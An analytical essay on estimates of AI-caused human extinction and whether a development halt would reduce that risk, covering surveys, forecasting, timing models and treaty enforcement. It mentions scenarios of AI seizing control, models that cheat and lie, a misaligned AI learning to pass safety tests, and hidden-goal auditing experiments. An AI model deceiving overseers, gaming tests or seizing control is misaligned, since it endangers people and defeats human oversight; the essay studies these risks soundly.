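Some of the disagreement remains after these adjustments. Even if progress is rapid, the institute's median expert puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at only 5%. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice as high, even though it is for a worse outcome and a much earlier deadline. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same question about extinction, and their estimates still differed by a factor of six.

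### From mass death to extinction

Estimates of extinction differ partly because people imagine different causes. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026, sort the possibilities by asking whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has five classes, each with a story:

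- Nobody intends to kill. Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve.
- States do. Drones that attack automatically when a rival crosses a fixed line turn border clashes into a world war.
- Institutions do. A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen, after vaccinating its own staff.
- Individuals do. Terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds until they have a plan that works.
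- AI does. AI systems seize control, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the remaining humans as raw material.

Any AI-caused killing of humanity fits at least one of the five classes, so people have to avoid all of them to survive. Readers can use the list to check whether an estimate leaves out a route, but not to work out how likely any route is. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities.

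They also count events that kill "all or almost all" humans. In their story about states, the war kills almost everyone, and in their story about the robotics company, the pathogen kills most people. Neither outcome is necessarily extinction, since 8 million people would still be alive if 99.9% of humanity died.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the gap between catastrophe and extinction as a separate part of the argument. People might survive even a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. For a disaster caused by a dangerous AI to end in extinction, the harm has to spread worldwide, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then survival and recovery have to fail as well. Humans live in many places and under very different conditions, so the last step needs its own evidence, beyond showing that AI could wreck the global economy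 or start a terrible war.

How likely people are to survive a collapse depends on its cause. An epidemic may never reach an isolated island, and a war may end when the armies can no longer fight. A hostile superintelligence that survived the disaster could keep searching for survivors, or take the land and sunlight they needed. The difference between collapse and extinction is therefore a good objection to high estimates of extinction risk based on engineered viruses or automated war. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the AI itself to remain and to have a reason to remove people.

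Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that much of the relevant evidence lies outside AI research. He splits risk into a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. If an AI helps someone make a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, so epidemiologists know more about the danger than people who test language models. He suggests that someone might invent the same virus a little later without AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, similarly argue that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology.

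These points are strongest for the classes in which humans intend to kill. Even in those, a few years' delay can still matter by giving people time to build up vaccines and defences. For a machine that acts on its own, Benthall would look to the history of conquest, the supply chains that AI needs, and the ways people could sabotage them. AI researchers have no special expertise in any of these, which is a reason not to rely on their survey answers alone.

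### How people arrive at a number

Some people estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, as Bentham's Bulldog did. Others listen to the arguments and choose a number that matches how worried they feel. Irving bases his estimate of about even odds on an argument about capabilities, motives and human responses, but he offers it mainly to show how much is unresolved.

However, ignorance alone doesn't lead to any particular probability. Someone who knows nothing might give extinction and survival 50% each. If they split survival into living freely and living under the control of machines, the same reasoning gives extinction only a third. To reach 50%, Irving therefore needs his reasons for thinking both outcomes are realistic.

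The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described weighing those reasons as an outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025. He mainly argued then that an AI could want to kill everybody only if it had wants at all, and that it wasn't clear it would have any. He now places his old objections in the first layer of the debate, the arguments that occur to people straight away and already have well-known replies.

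Sienicki and Sienicki give a reply to this objection, that instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to feel anything. They also give a response to that reply, that a capable AI needn't seek power, because this depends on the system and the limits people put on it. Someone who stops at the objection may be confident that the risk is near zero, and someone who stops at the reply may be confident that it is near 100%.

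Gowers also says he put off looking into the risk because he feared he might come to believe it was something like 30% within five years, and would then have to change his life. He agreed to advise Tsimerman's new safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be, and he says he is still too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

His account is a reason to give less weight to low estimates from people who haven't engaged with the replies, who may include many of the researchers who answer surveys. But it doesn't show that the people who have studied the arguments most closely are right. PauseAI warns that people who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety work.

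More answers don't necessarily mean more evidence, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a typical answer of 10%. Language models learn from human writing, including writing about p(doom), so their agreement probably reflects which number is common in that writing more than what will happen.

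### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar case in detail. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records, and later deaths would have shown if it was wrong. An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction can't be corrected this way. If someone puts it at 30% and humanity survives, that outcome is consistent with the estimate, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check it.

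A forecaster's past success doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Superforecasters earn their reputations on events such as elections and ceasefires, where the answer arrives soon and similar events have happened before, neither of which is true of human extinction. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that even a personal estimate depends on how someone classifies the event. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or the arrival of a new form of intelligence, and each classification suggests different odds.

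The essay also borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. People face risk when they can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty when they understand a situation too poorly to do so. The essay argues that writing "15%" makes uncertainty look like risk. It concludes that estimates running from 0% to 99%, with no way to choose between them, are about as useful as no number at all.

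This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement. It also shows that most published estimates must be badly wrong, since they can't all be close to the truth. But it doesn't show that the true risk is small. Someone who says the odds are unknowable can't object to a halt by saying that extinction is very unlikely, because that is also an estimate.

Governments have to decide anyway, and people seem able to roughly compare a risk with their tolerance for it, even without exact figures. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a 2026 survey in which 61% of national security practitioners put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This is close to asking whether p has reached p*, although for catastrophe rather than extinction. *AI researchers sound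 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither survey shows that respondents judged the risk correctly.

The Cosmos Institute recommends that governments act without a headline probability, as they do when they prepare for pandemics. They can fund several approaches at once, set limits on observable harms, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and require projects to meet milestones before committing more money. This is sensible advice for choosing research projects but less helpful for deciding on a halt, which is reversible but not cheap. Limits on observable harms also work only if smaller harms come before the fatal one, which Yudkowsky denies in his argument about the first critical try.

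Gowers gives an example of a decision that doesn't require an estimate of p(doom). If mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk fell from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But somebody still has to estimate the 0.1-point reduction, and the data for that are no better than the data for p(doom).

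### What each argument needs

The likelihood argument needs a high estimate with good reasons behind it. Surveys don't provide one, since the median AI researcher gave 5% and even the institute's experts gave 10% for a milder outcome by 2100. Irving's estimate of 50% is high, but A, the imaginary person who accepts a risk of up to 50%, still would not halt. Irving also doesn't claim to know the probability precisely enough to tell 50% from 40%. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to rely on the causal case, which runs from how developers train AI to what a superintelligence would do.

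The safety-standard argument needs only a lower limit on the risk. Someone who rejects every high estimate can still support it if they can't honestly put the risk below about 1%, or even 0.1%. The next table roughly estimates the risk of extinction implied by the institute's median forecasts, multiplying them by the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, based on the experts' and superforecasters' ratios from 2022.

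| Scenario | AI kills over 10% of people | Extinction, if the share is 30% | Extinction, if the share is one in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.024% | 0.009% |
| Rapid progress, by 2030 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| Slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.22% |
| Rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 3% | 1.1% |

The shares come from forecasts about all causes, and AI could be more likely than war or disease to kill the survivors. Still, seven of the eight figures for extinction are above B's tolerance of one in ten thousand, or 0.01%, and the eighth, for slow progress by 2030 with the lower share, is just under it. With Aaronson's tolerance of 2%, only one of the eight would justify a halt. So B can be defended without settling the dispute between Irving and LeCun, but someone with Aaronson's tolerance has to settle much of it.

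The zero-tolerance argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability, but its supporters still need a reason to treat extinction by AI as more than a bare possibility. A coherent story isn't enough, because Otto Rössler also had one about how the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

Physicists could cite natural collisions that had destroyed nothing as evidence against catastrophe, but there are no earlier superintelligences to provide similar evidence about AI. Many people who build AI also take the danger seriously. Together, these points are enough to make extinction a realistic concern, even though, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, many of the scenarios depend on abilities that no system has yet shown.

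### Evidence that could narrow the range

Forecasters can build a record on questions about AI that have answers within a few years. The institute's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Success on such questions would be more relevant to forecasting extinction than success on elections, though it wouldn't prove that someone can forecast extinction.

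Researchers can also test separate steps in the argument, such as whether training makes models deceptive, whether bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others, and whether models that pass a safety test behave differently afterwards. Biologists can study how quickly a society could detect and contain an engineered virus, and engineers can work out how long power stations and chip factories would run without people. If these facilities would need human workers for decades, an AI would have a strong reason to keep many people alive that long.

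Small experiments have limits, though. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the claim that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause extinction, and asks what features a model of the world must have to be useful for evaluating that claim. If a simulation leaves out something the argument depends on, its results, good or bad, are not evidence about the real risk.

A test can bring two people's estimates of the risk closer together only if they expect different results. Suppose a researcher thinks catastrophe is 95% likely, and a new alignment method faces a series of hard tests. The method has a 90% chance of passing each test if AI is on course to be safe, and a 60% chance if AI is on course for catastrophe. Each pass then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 60/90. After five independent passes, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, so the probability falls from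 95% to about 71%. But if the researcher expects a 90% pass rate in both cases, because a misaligned AI would learn to pass, the same five passes don't change the estimate.

More tests that pessimists already expect AI to pass would therefore do little to settle the dispute. Tests that a deceptive system should fail would help more. For instance, one team could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a second team could try to discover it. If the second team kept finding the goal even as the models became better at hiding it, pessimists would have a reason to lower their estimates. If it kept missing the goal, then finding no hidden goal in any other model would be much weaker evidence that the model had none.

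## Whether a halt would lower the risk of extinction

The simple rule p > p* leaves out what happens under a halt. Anyone who wants a halt to prevent extinction has to compare the total risk of extinction with and without one, counting other dangers and the chance that somebody breaks the halt. Unlike Manson's objection to precaution, which requires only that catastrophe be possible, this comparison requires some idea of how likely each outcome is.

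### A model that counts only extinction

Binder's 2021 model makes the comparison in a simple form, considering only whether humanity survives the launch of a superintelligence, however long that takes. Bostrom instead counts the years of life that people alive today would gain or lose.

Write P0 for the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone if people launched it today. Safety research lowers that chance at a rate of s a year. The background risk, h, is the yearly probability of extinction from other causes during the wait, and Binder assumes that a safe launch ends it for good. If people launch after t years, humanity survives with probability

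e^(−ht) × (1 − P0 × e^(−st))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Each extra year lowers the first and raises the second. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk from AI has fallen to

h / (h + s)

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20% now and falls each year by 5% of its current value, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. The total risk is then lowest if people launch after about 46 years, when the risk from AI is down to 2%. Including the background risk during the wait, the total is 6.4%, compared with 20% if they launch now. The table shows how these results change under different assumptions.

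| AI risk now | Yearly fall in AI risk | Background risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 46 years | 2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.01% | 92 years | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 3.6 years | 17% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 79 years | 9% | 16% |
| 20% | None | 0.1% | None | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 78 years | 2% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | None | 1% | 1% |
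| 1% | 5% | 0.01% | 32 years | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even someone who cares only about preventing extinction would therefore not wait for zero risk, though they might wait for most of a century. With the inputs in the first row, a halt of only ten years would still cut the total risk from 20% to 13%.

If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds background risk, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even if the launch is 99% likely to kill everyone. This odd result arises because the model assigns no value to the time before a launch. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence, and the accumulated risk would take more than 220 years to reach 20%. Someone who values those centuries could reasonably prefer a permanent ban to a launch with a 20% risk of extinction that research can't reduce.

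### How large the background risk is

Binder's figure of 0.1% a year has a weak basis. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on climate change, assumed the same number as an upper bound in its modelling, according to *Current estimates for likelihood of x-risk*.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) collected forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 1.56% from AI and about 0.3% from all other causes together. Spread evenly, that 0.3% is roughly 0.004% a year. *Is it so much to ask* gave about 5% by 2100 for all causes except AI, or roughly 0.07% a year, but its estimate is for existential catastrophe, which can include disasters that leave survivors.

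Forecasters disagree enormously even about a single cause of extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that answers from the 2022 forecasting tournament put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war between about 0.0009% and 0.02%, depending on how one combines them. The paper's own estimate is millions of times lower, about 6 in a trillion. The record of past events can't settle the matter because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species*, the events that could cause human extinction have been either very rare or unprecedented.

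Many advocates of a halt don't need a precise figure for background risk. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a twentieth each year, waiting lowers the overall risk of extinction as long as background risk is below 1.25% a year, which is more than twelve times the Stern Review's upper bound. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 1%, with the same rate of decline, waiting helps only if background risk is below 0.05% a year. Published estimates of background risk are both above and below that threshold.

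Background risk might also change during a halt. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) discusses the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has created dangers that it may later remove. If the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, slowing down keeps people in the dangerous period for longer. Advocates of a halt can reply that the danger they fear comes from the advance itself, and that a halt on AI needn't stop work on vaccines or arms control. A halt might also lower background risk by denying terrorists a stronger AI to help them design a virus, though a conflict over enforcing the halt could raise it.

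### Whether safety research can progress during a halt

A halt improves safety only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Gan models a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, which is not the same as extinction. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In the model, a month's pause is worthwhile if

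m × A > w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the share of it that the month's research removes, and w is the danger during that month from models already in use. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only prolongs exposure to those models.

In Gan's model, a month of research at what Gan assumes is the usual level of safety effort removes 8.3% of all later danger, and a year removes about 64%. If research were that productive, the best wait in the first row of the table would fall from 46 years to about five. But Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a well-regulated slowdown would cut the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes a similar benefit, it can't show that a pause would work so well.

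Sceptics think that safety research will stall without stronger models to study. A supporter of an early halt can point to the problems researchers haven't yet solved in existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement, notes that users can still trick frontier models into breaking their rules, and that models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so researchers could continue to work on these problems. Their solutions may not work on a superintelligence, however.

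The AI Futures Project proposes stopping later. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which describes what the writers recommend, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They keep developing AI until it matches top human experts, then pause. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, vast numbers of expert-level AIs would use the pause to work on alignment, perhaps much faster than people could, while other AIs and human testers checked them. If that work failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

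This plan could make safety research far more productive, but it depends on AI systems that are capable enough to be dangerous. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, because such systems might produce a superintelligence within months. So even people who support a halt disagree about whether it should come before or after the AI systems most useful for research are built.

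### Rivals and secret projects

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a common objection to a halt, the Center for American Progress reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

In its draft agreement, MIRI largely accepts the point about a country that stops alone. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the two countries agreed to stop but the halt wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants worldwide rules and a way to verify compliance. Governments would locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025, and restrict research into better algorithms.

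*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, gives a leader slightly more time. A rival six months behind might need a year to catch a leader that stopped, because in Gan's example about four-fifths of the rival's initial progress comes from the leader's work. But half-measures by one country can increase the global risk. A cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader near the end, when models are most dangerous, and allows a less careful rival to catch up.

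A pause by both countries works much better, provided that the first superhuman AI removes the danger posed by the second. In that case, a two-year pause cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If each country instead goes on to build its own system, the risk after the same pause is 79%. Binder's model similarly assumes that one safe launch ends every other danger. To do that, a safe superintelligence might have to stop other people from building unsafe ones. This would require enormous power, and many governments would resist it.

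Gan also argues that an agreement becomes harder to keep as chips improve. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply. After two years of pausing, a rival that cheats needs less than six months to catch the leader, instead of a year. Countries have to spend more and more on monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. With the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, cooperation can last about 19 months. It can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research, and nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never reach an agreement.

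These are months, whereas in Binder's model a halt often needs to last decades. The payoffs are invented, so 19 months is not a forecast, but the gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants a long halt. The best reply is that governments could limit chip production so that computing power doesn't keep doubling, and monitoring every large data centre would make it difficult to use existing chips in secret. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would help even before either side had agreed to stop.

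Deterrence is also far from certain to prevent cheating. In Gan's example, at the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that misjudged its own interests could still end the halt.

Governments might also judge the risk by their own survival instead of humanity's. By Binder's formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch AI once the risk from it fell to 17%, even though humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 2%. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could raise the total risk if it made AI just safe enough for such a government to launch.

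### Restarting, and pausing only when tests show danger

A halt can also go wrong when it ends. Chips would have become cheaper, and researchers would have ideas they hadn't been allowed to try, so AI could improve much faster than before. Such a jump is worrying given Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, because a system far stronger than the last one gives people less warning. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

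The size of the jump matters a lot. In the ten-year halt described above, the risk from launching falls from 20% to 12%. If a rush at the end multiplied that 12% by 1.6, the halt would not lower the overall risk of extinction.

Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the limits in stages. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year pause, developers could match their old pace with an eighth of their computers instead of half and use many of the rest for safety research. If the pause comes at the very beginning and developers then keep to the old pace, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If a similar pause starts six weeks later, restarting with the usual half of their computers leaves the chance at 20%. Staged limits would require governments to keep enforcing the rules when companies were most eager to move ahead.

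Some safety researchers prefer a conditional pause. Governments would agree in advance on tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Development would continue until a model came close to passing, then stop until the developer could show that the danger was under control. Compared with an immediate halt, this would give researchers stronger models to study and the public clearer evidence of danger, and companies would not have to give up anything yet. People who think the risk is remote could also support it, because they would expect the pause never to start.

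Extra years of progress before a halt could be valuable. Suppose a ten-year halt today would cut the risk from AI by only 1% a year, while the same halt with stronger models would cut it by 5% a year. If the risk is 20% when each halt begins, the early halt would remove about 2 percentage points and the later one about 8. Waiting would then be worthwhile if building the stronger models carried less than about a 6% risk of extinction.

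The tests may come too late for a pause to help. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A pause stops being useful at about month 15 if developers give all their computing power to customers, and at about month 17 if they move their research computers to safety work. Gan also examined a case that favours waiting, in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. Starting a year-long pause at month nine is then best, with a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if the pause starts at once. Pausing early adds little risk in this case, but pausing a few months too late could lose nearly all the benefit.

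Supporters of an immediate halt also point out that governments take years to negotiate treaties. A conditional pause would need inspectors and agreed tests before the dangerous model existed, and companies would have an incentive to dispute the results. A simple limit on training is harder to get around. The strongest version of the conditional proposal therefore requires governments to start setting up the treaty, inspections and tests now, much as MIRI's proposed Off Switch does.

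### Whether human extinction is the right thing to count

The comparison so far has treated extinction by AI and extinction by a virus as equally bad. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) disputes this in *The standard case for delaying AI*. He responds to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often defend delay by counting possible future lives.

An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would prevent any future lives. Barnett argues that AI might instead replace humans and build a flourishing civilisation of its own. He says a utilitarian who cares impartially about the wellbeing of all sentient beings should not mind whether those beings are human. He still thinks the death of everyone alive would be terrible. But a delay would also harm people alive today, so he concludes that the usual argument for delay depends on a preference for the human species.

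His point can shorten the best wait in Binder's model. Suppose that a future run by AI would be half as valuable as one in which humans survived, while a virus or a nuclear war would leave nothing of value. With the inputs in the first row of the table, the best wait falls from 46 years to 33. If the AI future were 90% as valuable, the best wait would be only about five months.

One critic replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparable in value, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubts speciesist. It is an open question whether AI systems will be conscious or have preferences that matter morally. Another critic thought future humans would share far more of our values than AI would, because they would inherit our genes and culture. The critic also argued that people today have obligations to the next generation and no right to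 trade away its influence.

Barnett answered that an AI civilisation might be better or worse than ours, and that human data and training would shape its values. He accepts that there could be a utilitarian case for delay, for instance if AI systems would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering, but complains that people rarely make it. Still, not knowing whether the outcome would be better or worse doesn't make a gamble with everyone's life attractive, particularly when people could wait and learn more about AI minds.

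He calculated how a pause would affect people alive now. Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would save about 80 million lives in expectation. But if AI medicine could have prevented every death in that decade, about 680 million people would die because of the pause. The critic who had questioned the value of an AI civilisation agreed that a pause would lose more lives than it saved if it cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future people counted for nothing, but he expected a larger reduction. The assumption about medicine is also very generous. If AI could have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the pause would lead to 68 million deaths, slightly fewer than the number of lives it would save.

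Barnett's argument applies mainly to utilitarians. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he wrote that delay seemed clearly beneficial from only one of the three moral perspectives he considered, and that he didn't find that perspective convincing. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk killing people without their permission needn't assume that humans matter more than machines.

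### Which argument depends on which input

Background risk, the chance of extinction from causes other than AI, is the greatest problem for the zero-tolerance argument. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, it takes about 336 years to reach one in 100 million. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 29% chance of dying out in that time, which is higher than the 20% risk from launching immediately. At 0.01% a year, the chance would be about 3%, so a very strict limit could still make sense. Someone who insists on zero risk from AI would wait forever, and can defend that only by valuing the years before extinction or by expecting background risk to fall towards zero.

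The likelihood argument can hold even if cheating is likely. A thinks extinction is 95% likely. Even if a secret project would be certain to kill everyone, a ten-year halt would lower the total risk at the first row's rates of safety progress and background risk, unless the chance that such a project launched first was above 88%. The possibility that safety research makes no progress is a bigger problem for A. In that case, the argument supports only a permanent ban, as Yampolskiy's does, which would have to hold for as long as people want to survive.

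Cheating and a rush at the end of a halt weaken the safety-standard argument more than the argument that catastrophe is likely, because a moderate risk can easily get worse. B puts the risk at 10%. If a secret project would carry a 40% risk, a 9% chance that it launched first would cancel the benefit of the same ten-year halt. B therefore needs much better evidence than A does that governments can enforce a halt. Someone who objects only to the lack of consent needs that evidence too, since a secret project would also go ahead without consent.
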